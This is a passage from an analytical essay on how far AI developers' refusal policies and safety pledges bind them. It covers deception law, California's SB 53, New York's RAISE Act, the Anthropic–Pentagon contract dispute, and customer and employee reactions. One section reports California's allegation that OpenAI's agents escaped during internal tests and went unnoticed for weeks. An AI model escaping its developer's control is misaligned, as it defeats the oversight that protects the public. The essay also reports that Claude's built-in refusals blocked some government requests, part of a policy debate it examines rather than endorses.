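The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps its methods secret could score zero, and one that publicizes its work well might score higher than it deserves. The researchers also could not tell whether a company tested its models because it had promised to or would have done so anyway. Some promises were so loose that a company could satisfy them with work it was already doing. The study does establish that outsiders often could not check whether a company had kept the promises it made at the White House.

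### Deception law

A false claim about a refusal policy may already be illegal. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and lets public prosecutors seek court orders and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The claim doesn't have to describe the product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court allowed a suit over what Nike had told the public about working conditions in its suppliers' factories.

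These laws work best against false statements about the present. Suppose a developer's website states that no customer may use its model for mass surveillance, but the company has secretly exempted one government agency. The statement misleads customers who read it and care about the issue. If the company instead deletes the statement before granting the exemption, it has not lied. A promise about the future is fraudulent if the company never meant to keep it, but a company that meant to keep it and later changed its mind has a good defense.

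The Federal Trade Commission has occasionally gone further, as it did in 2004 against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then did so. It later rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had collected under the old ones. It had to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agree not to make such changes retroactively without customers' consent. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back. Few people give an AI developer anything so definite in return for a refusal policy, although a customer who paid for a year's service because of one might have a similar complaint.

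Securities law protects investors from misleading statements, but courts often dismiss claims about general ideals. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over its ethics code, which its chief executive had violated, because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone would obey it. Courts would probably treat "We develop AI responsibly" the same way, while a specific statement about what customers may do with a model would be easier to test. Investors must generally also show that they lost money, so they would have no claim if a developer dropped a refusal policy and its share price rose.

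### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In addition to general deception law, California has the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law covers help with biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks by AI systems acting without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It also forbids materially false statements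 about how the company manages these risks or follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company still decides what to promise. It must review the framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. The legislature set no minimum standard for the justification and gave nobody the power to reject it.

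Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. A court might count several violations in one episode, and the publicity could cost more than the fine. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers and violations, which makes the attorney general more likely to learn of a secret breach.

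For example, suppose a developer's framework promises that its models will refuse all help with designing dangerous viruses, and a customer offers $100 million for a version without that refusal. If the developer supplies it while the promise stands, it risks a fine of $1 million, or 1 percent of the price. If it amends the framework first, it breaks no promise and only has to publish its reasons within 30 days, by which time the customer may already be using the model.

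The law does not cover every refusal policy. A ban on mass surveillance would usually fall outside it, because surveillance rarely kills 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property in one incident. A developer can also keep its legal duties separate from its more ambitious promises. Anthropic does this openly, and its announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that addresses the legal requirements. A separate legal document makes sense because different governments have different requirements. But the duty to comply applies to the framework the statute requires, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy may not be covered.

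New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, will apply from January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what their own frameworks said. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Under the final law, as in California, a developer's obligations depend largely on what it writes in its own framework.

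### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face that July. The press release announcing the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation. Bonta had accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but his office was evidently willing to do more than negotiate.

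The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings claims under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which lets officials ask a court to stop conduct that endangers a community. The two statutes named in the title do not include SB 53, but the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices can cover violations of other laws.

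The suit does rely on what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company gave assurances of strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests, then ignored or missed signs over several weeks that its agents had escaped. ABC 10 News San Diego's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports it as a case partly about deceptive safety claims. If the state proves these allegations, it will have shown that a developer can be liable for describing safeguards it did not have, which is a familiar kind of deception claim. That would not establish that a developer must keep safeguards it no longer wants.

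In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into its public models but deliberately omits or removes them from the versions it trains and tests internally. This can be reasonable, since testers cannot find out what a model is capable of if it refuses every dangerous request. But it shows a gap in many refusal policies, because outsiders can learn little about the internal versions from a promise about how the public model behaves.

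### Punishing a breach and preventing an amendment

Each of these laws increases the penalties for breaking a pledge, but amending the pledge remains an easier way to abandon it. The laws may encourage amendment, because a company that faces fines for breaking specific promises has a reason to replace them with vague ones. A developer that writes "we will apply appropriate safeguards" is much harder to sue than one that writes "our models will refuse."

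The laws still discourage secret breaches, and a company that has to change its policy openly gives customers, employees and legislators a chance to respond. They would have more time to respond if the company had to announce the change in advance. OpenAI's agreement with California already requires 21 days' notice to the attorney general before the company changes its mission. A legislature could require, say, 90 days' public notice before a developer weakened a published safeguard, with an exception for emergencies if someone outside the company approved it.

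Forbidding amendments altogether would probably backfire by leading companies to promise less. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had expected people to treat it as permanent, and a company's lawyers would presumably advise similar caution about any promise it could not legally withdraw.

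## Contract terms and the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can rewrite a pledge alone but needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. A contract may therefore protect a refusal policy better than a pledge does, depending on which party made the promise.

An ordinary use restriction binds only the customer, and the developer can waive it, perhaps with a short email. A contract binds the developer only if someone else has the right to enforce the restriction. For example, a developer could promise a hospital chain that it would never sell its models to anyone for mass surveillance, and agree that the chain could cancel and get a refund if it did. Selling to an agency for that purpose would then make financial sense only if the agency's business was worth more than the hospital chain's. Such clauses seem to be rare, probably because few customers care enough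 about what other customers do to bargain over it. The developer could also offer the hospital chain a discount to release it from the promise.

### DeepMind's sale and Microsoft's license

When Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly secured an ethics board to oversee the laboratory's technology and a ban on using it for military or intelligence purposes. Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, confirmed both conditions in a 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Google made these promises to the sellers as DeepMind's new owner, so on paper the sellers could enforce them. But the founders worked for Google after the sale, and the other shareholders had been paid for their shares and had no loss to sue over.

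Google never published the agreement or named the ethics board's members. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended long negotiations over more independence for DeepMind, and that a group made up mostly of Google executives would review the ethics of its work. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. The combined unit builds the Gemini models, which Google sells to customers including the Pentagon. Google does not appear to have announced a repeal of the military condition, but seems to have let it lapse during the reorganization, without public objection from the people best placed to object. Hassabis led the merged unit and co-wrote the 2025 essay that accompanied Google's removal of its ban on weapons work.

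OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft restricted the investor instead. When Microsoft began investing in 2019, its license excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had built AGI. In principle, the board could stop Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from selling OpenAI's most powerful systems.

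Because OpenAI held that right, it could trade it away. The Information reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately tied AGI to the ability to earn about $100 billion in profits, which turned a judgment about the technology into a financial milestone. In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for its restructuring, and the two companies rewrote the clause. An independent panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI, but Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. The panel made a self-serving declaration harder, but a declaration would no longer take the models away from Microsoft, which had been the purpose of the original clause.

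Ben & Jerry's merger agreement with Unilever gave the subsidiary itself the right to sue, but even that did not reverse Unilever's sale of its Israeli business.

### The restrictions on military use of Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested two ordinary use restrictions. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts.

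American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into the Pentagon's work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed deals of the same size. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting."

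By January 2026, Anthropic had already relaxed its terms for the military. Its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers was less restrictive than its commercial policy and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

The contract was a weak way to prevent the uses it prohibited, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction. It could not read the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores. If an analyst had used Claude to sift through Americans' private data, the company might have learned of it only from a whistleblower or the press.

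Trained refusals did have some practical effect. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington later noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. Both the contract and the training therefore mattered to the Pentagon, although the negotiations were about the contract.

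### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons on its own. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

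Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who handled the talks, later testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is right, even these two restrictions could be waived. His account also helps explain why the Pentagon objected, since a commander might have had to phone a supplier during an operation.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. But he said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to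 supply Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats are inconsistent, because one implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential. Hegseth never carried out the threat to compel Anthropic. If he had done so successfully, the strength of Anthropic's commitment would hardly have mattered, because no charter, trust or contract lets a company refuse a valid legal order.

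Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during a six-month transition. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic responded that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position.

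### The designation and the courts

The talks nevertheless continued. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach an agreement. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In San Francisco, Lin issued an injunction on March 26 that blocked the government-wide ban, the boycott by military contractors and one of the two designations. She left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. As quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight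 to "financial harm to a single private company" than to avoiding interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

Lin made her ruling final on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticizing it in public, in violation of the First Amendment. The Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but it could not use that power to punish a critic as a warning to others.

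The Pentagon continued removing Claude. On September 10, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk because the court in Washington had not blocked that designation. He told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports that Michael admitted the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model.

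On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the remaining designation 2–1. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

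The judges also seem to have interpreted one episode differently. During an overseas military operation, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon supplier about Claude's role in it. The majority in Washington treated the question as a dispute over what the contract allowed. Lin noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before any punishment, that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation. When a restriction's scope is unclear, even a question from the developer can look like a threat to withdraw.

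On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. So as December began, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for the military. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business with those contractors and its chance to sell to other agencies.

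### What refusing cost

The direct loss was what remained of the $200 million agreement. About eight of its twenty-four months had passed when the Pentagon canceled it. If the military had planned to spend the full amount at an even pace, roughly $133 million was left:

200 × 16 ÷ 24 ≈ 133

The real figure is probably lower, because $200 million was a ceiling.

Anthropic feared far larger losses from its other customers. It told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and its 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian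 agency.

Anthropic gave these estimates while trying to show a court how badly it had suffered. It sounded calmer when addressing its customers. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says that the designation letter did not affect the vast majority of them. Each statement suited its audience, but both can be true because the letter was much narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

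The full set of punishments was in force for only about four weeks before Lin's injunction. Defense News reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has cost it billions in lost business, but Lin's August order describes losses on that scale as something the company feared if the measures survived. A reasonable guess is that refusing cost Anthropic between $100 million and a few billion dollars in revenue by the end of 2026. The lower half of that range seems more likely because the injunction came so early. Even $3 billion would be about 4 percent of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic owed under its contracts for the twelve months after September 2026, so the loss was serious but not ruinous.

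Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could still cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that Anthropic's lawyers considered this harm possible, not that it had already happened.

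The dispute also hurt others. Trade associations told Lin that their members had lost contracts and might have to rebuild products that contained Anthropic's work. The Pentagon had to replace a model that its secretary had praised. One official told Vincent that he paid for Claude at home, where he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, although he blamed the difference mostly on the limits of the military platform. At Anthropic, the lost revenue hurt everyone who held stock, including the founders and many employees. Despite Trump's threat, there is no sign that any executive has faced a personal legal penalty.

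### What yielding might have cost

Nobody has estimated what accepting the Pentagon's terms would have cost Anthropic. The company would have kept the contract, at least for a time, and perhaps its standing with the administration, but it would have risked losing customers and employees who had believed in its restrictions. If Claude had contributed to a wrongful killing or a surveillance scandal, Anthropic would have shared the blame, having warned in writing that the model was not ready.

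A rough calculation shows how large that loss of trust would have had to be. Suppose that on February 27 the company expected to lose the remaining $133 million for certain, and saw an even chance that the courts would let the wider punishment stand at a cost of $3 billion. The expected cost of refusing, in billions, was then

0.133 + 0.5 × 3 ≈ 1.63.

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, also an invented number, that is a little over 3 percent of a year's sales. If Anthropic's managers thought that yielding would drive away more business than that, refusing was profitable as well as principled. If they thought hardly anyone would leave, they gave up money for the policy. The record doesn't show which they believed.

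Yielding might not have ended the pressure either. The government's lawyers later argued that Anthropic could secretly alter its models in advance whatever the contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms. Her reading is probably too strong, because Hegseth had offered a way out on February 24 and Michael was still trying to close a deal on March 4. But a company that gives up two restrictions under threat teaches its customer that threats work, and the customer may return with another demand.

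### What kept the restrictions in place

Anthropic's contract helped slightly in keeping its refusal policy in place. The two restrictions were already in force, so the Pentagon had to ask for a change, and Anthropic could keep its policy by not signing. But nothing in the contract prevented the company from agreeing, and it did agree to drop most of the other restrictions.

Anthropic's charter would have protected its directors whether they agreed or refused to remove the two limits. The company invoked its mission in court, saying that removing them would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had created it. Its complaint began from the same idea, according to *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation* (Beck, 2026). No stockholder is known to have sued over the lost revenue, though an ordinary company's directors could probably have defended the refusal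 too.

There is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust affected the outcome. Lin's account of the negotiations describes the roles of Amodei and the company's head of policy but does not mention the trustees. The trust's existence may have reassured managers that investors could not replace them for losing a contract, though the founders' own power would have done much the same.

Public statements probably mattered more. Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled repression, and newspapers were covering the talks. By February 26, Anthropic could no longer compromise quietly, because both its position and the outcome were going to be public. Schelling thought a reputation could serve as a stake under those conditions.

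Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's punishment, and that the company's private bargaining position alone would not have led to it. The same criticism gave Anthropic its best legal argument, because Lin based her ruling on its right to free speech. A developer that refused in silence might provoke less anger, but it would have a weaker case if the government punished it anyway. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit majority treated the rejected contract term as reason enough to exclude the company.

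Employees were also watching the dispute, and Anthropic's managers had reason to fear that some would leave. How staff and customers later responded is evidence about reputation, but it cannot show how much fear of that response influenced Amodei in February.

The simplest explanation for the refusal is the founders' convictions. Amodei had written about these dangers long before the deadline, he conceded nearly everything else, and he refused without knowing whether a court would help. But a chief executive who cared only about the company's reputation for safety might have done the same.

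Comparing Anthropic's own commitments helps a little. On February 24, the day Hegseth set his deadline, the company's revised Responsible Scaling Policy took effect without the old promise to pause development. That week, Anthropic dropped one well-known commitment and defended two others at considerable expense. Its charter, trust and founders were the same in each case, so they alone can't explain the difference.

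The two cases differed in several ways. Anthropic might have lost its place at the front of the industry by holding to the pause, while keeping the two restrictions put a limited part of its sales at risk. Its leaders had stopped believing in the pause but still believed in the restrictions. The company revised its scaling policy on its own schedule, whereas Hegseth's public ultimatum would have made any concession look like surrender. Each of these differences could explain what happened, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

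Nobody in charge at Anthropic is known to have wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, so the dispute apparently did not test whether the company's commitment devices could restrain leaders who did. It is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders would accept losses to keep these two restrictions, but weak evidence about what would happen under less willing leaders.

### The terms rivals accepted

xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline.

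OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's punishment. It said it shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it published part of the contract. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred it from using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. It also required the Pentagon to follow existing surveillance law. OpenAI said the models would run only on cloud systems where its own safeguards stayed in place, and that employees with security clearances would be involved. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI announced added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and required a separate agreement before agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could use the models.

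OpenAI's terms are weaker than Anthropic's in one important respect. OpenAI's limit on weapons largely repeats rules the government already has to follow, some of which the Pentagon writes itself, while Anthropic wanted to forbid certain uses even where they were legal. But OpenAI's safeguards, if they work as described, could block a request in practice, which Anthropic's contract could not. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was a competitor writing on the day his company lost its largest government customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight. A companion article to Biddle's reports that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for AI "designed to rarely say no," which suggests that the military wanted fewer refusals from the model as well as fewer limits in the contract.

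Google agreed in April to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose, according to The Information. The reported text stated that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful military decisions. Terms like these state the developer's preferences but let the customer decide how to use the models.

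Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a public-benefit charter and a mission guardian, yet it accepted terms that Anthropic rejected. Those devices are evidently not enough to produce a refusal, so they cannot by themselves explain Anthropic's.

### What one refusal can achieve

If the aim is to keep AI out of mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, one company's refusal does little once its rivals have agreed. A customer with several suppliers needs only one of them to say yes. Suppose there are four suppliers and each has an even chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is then

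0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percent.

The real chance may be lower, because suppliers watch what happens to one another. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. On February 27, a competitor could see the consequences of refusal and the chance to win a valuable customer. Anthropic had used similar reasoning when it dropped its promise to pause, but it did not apply that reasoning to the Pentagon's demand.

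The two decisions differ somewhat, because a developer that turns down a customer loses some revenue but can keep developing its models. Refusing also keeps the company from taking part in something it thinks is wrong, whatever its rivals do, and for some employees that may be reason enough to refuse.

Anthropic's refusal had some practical effects. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work to other models. The dispute also drew attention to contract terms that might otherwise have stayed secret, and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance within days. It is impossible to say whether the Pentagon would have accepted that wording without the controversy.

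The D.C. Circuit's majority raised a different objection, that a private company should not be making these decisions. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new military technology is up to the president and the secretary of war. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to particular operations and was only declining to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe. That argument is easier to accept when the customer can buy from someone else. If every leading developer refused, the restriction would be much more effective, but elected officials would have a stronger complaint that a few companies were setting military policy.

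The government also kept working with Anthropic after declaring it a risk. In April 2026 the company offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and Lin cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to use it. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they included the two restrictions. At least in that case, though, rivals' willingness to accept the Pentagon's terms did not make Anthropic replaceable. A developer can probably refuse more while its model is clearly better than the alternatives.

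## Reputation with customers, employees and investors

A developer known for a restriction attracts customers and employees who care about it, and it may lose them if it drops the restriction. They can leave without going to court. When Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in February 2026, its managers could only guess how many customers and employees they would have lost by giving in.

Reputation holds a developer to a refusal policy only if people notice when the policy is dropped, those who object can go elsewhere, and their leaving costs the company more than the reversal earns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 5 million subscribers paying $240 a year. It drops a refusal policy, and 40 percent of them hear about it. A tenth of those want to leave, but only half of them find another model they like. The developer loses 100,000 subscribers and $24 million a year, so it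 still comes out ahead if the reversal wins it a contract worth $50 million a year. If every subscriber had heard, it would have lost $60 million a year and done better to keep the policy.

Customers of the developer with the best reputation find it particularly hard to switch to a better alternative. In February 2026, people who disliked OpenAI's Pentagon agreement could switch to Claude. If Anthropic had signed too, its disappointed customers would have had to choose among companies that had accepted similar terms, run a model themselves or give up chatbots. The choice has probably narrowed since. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others have all sought to work with the military, which some companies once broadly prohibited.

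### Tied hands and sunk costs

Governments also have trouble convincing others that they will keep their word. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a commitment credible. They can tie their hands, for instance by making a threat in public so that their own voters will punish them if they back down, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

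The difference matters for a refusal policy. Let v be what the policy is worth to managers for its own sake, T what they would lose in customers, staff and investors by dropping it, G what they would gain by dropping it, and S the money they have already spent to show they are serious. Keeping the policy is worth v − S to them, and dropping it is worth G − T − S. They keep it if

v + T > G.

S cancels out, so only T gives later managers who don't share their predecessors' convictions a reason to keep the policy.

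Anthropic's refusal both sank costs and tied its hands. The canceled Pentagon contract is a sunk cost. People who signed up for Claude because of the refusal gave Anthropic more to lose by later reversing itself, since they might leave. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely once someone challenges them. Anthropic ran a similar risk, because its public statements left little room for a quiet compromise.

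### What app users did

OpenAI announced its agreement with the US Department of War on the evening of Friday, February 27. The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times Friday's rate and one-star reviews rose 775 percent, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* by Lee (2026), an analyst at the app-data company Sensor Tower. Over the first four days, uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month. Claude's American downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, and on March 2 they passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

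These percentages are large, but their importance is uncertain. Lee does not say how many people uninstalled ChatGPT. Its daily American audience fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday, but people probably use chatbots less on weekends, and the audience was only 2 percent smaller than a week earlier. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude. By March 9, ChatGPT was back at the top of Apple's download chart, according to TBPN Digest (2026).

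The monthly figures are more useful for judging how long the effect lasted. *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs from the app-data company Apptopia, estimates each app's share of daily American users among the seven largest chatbot apps. The expense-management company Ramp counts how many of its business customers pay for each developer's products, in a series that starts with *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026).

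| 2026 | Claude, share of app users | ChatGPT, share of app users | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February | about 4% | 42% | 24.4% | about 35% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | 34.4% | 32.3% |

ChatGPT's share of app users fell by about 3.3 points in February, almost entirely before the Pentagon agreement, and by about the same amount in March. If the boycott sped up the decline, the effect is too small to see in these figures. Claude grew much faster in March than in February, and it kept its gains. Apptopia's figures show a further rise in April and put Claude at roughly 17 percent of the consumer app market by June.

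It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the refusal. In its first brief, Apptopia noted that Claude had been climbing since late January and mostly credited better products and advertising, but its data ended in February, before the biggest jump. In May, 65.8 percent of Claude's users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3 percent in January. Many people evidently added Claude without leaving ChatGPT, and OpenAI loses little when a customer does that.

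Organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed much larger numbers. *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported an early total, and the organizers later told *Raving Against the Machine* that 4.5 million people had joined. But they counted people who joined through social media or a petition, and nobody knows how many canceled a subscription.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates what a large boycott would cost OpenAI. If 10 million people left and 5 percent of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscriptions, or about $10 million a month and $120 million a year. That is about 0.4 percent of the $30 billion in revenue OpenAI was aiming for in 2026. OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, so a boycott of that size could have offset much of the contract's revenue, although neither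 sum would matter much to the company as a whole.

In response to the backlash, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," as eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports. The backlash probably helped bring about the stronger wording on surveillance that followed, but OpenAI kept the contract.

### What businesses paid for

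Business customers matter more to Anthropic than app users, and the government had given them a reason to leave by calling the company a supply-chain risk. Few seem to have left. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* reports that the share of Ramp customers paying for Anthropic's products rose by a record 6.3 percentage points in March, and concludes that businesses "shrugged it off." Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI among businesses for the first time.

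The refusal may not explain this growth, because Anthropic's share had already risen by almost 5 points in February, before most businesses could have reacted. OpenAI's share barely moved in March, when the boycott was at its height, and fell in April, after the news had faded. Ramp's data also cover only its own customers. The refusal probably did not drive away many businesses and may have attracted some.

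Businesses also might not leave a developer for dropping a restriction. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that Anthropic could lose its lead because cheaper models were good enough for many tasks and Claude had suffered frequent outages. If customers choose developers for reasons like these, T may be small.

Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause development in the same week as the Pentagon dispute, and there was no comparable rush to uninstall Claude. Digiday's *In graphic detail* suggests that the public was responding to "the fight it can see — not the fine print it can't." The dispute had a deadline, involved the president of the United States, and gave each side someone to blame. The change to the scaling policy was a long document about hypothetical future models. Most refusal policies are more like that document, so a developer that edits one when there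 is no public dispute can expect a milder response than OpenAI got. Digiday also cites scores of how positively people discussed the two companies. OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3 out of 100 after its agreement, while Anthropic's rose only from 61.2 to 63.9.

### What employees did

Employees are better placed than customers to enforce a refusal policy. They may be the ones asked to build a product the policy forbids, so they can discover a breach that the company hides from everyone else. Skilled AI researchers are also hard to replace and have many other job offers.

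Employees had their best-known success at Google in 2018. About 4,000 of them, roughly 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent company, signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage project, and promise never to build "warfare technology." About a dozen resigned. On June 1, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and a week later it published the principles that ruled out work on weapons.

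Giving in to the protest cost Google fairly little. It had reportedly told staff that the Maven contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails suggested that managers hoped it would eventually bring in as much as $250 million a year. Maven continued with other suppliers. The protest also led to a written rule, which Google deleted in 2025.

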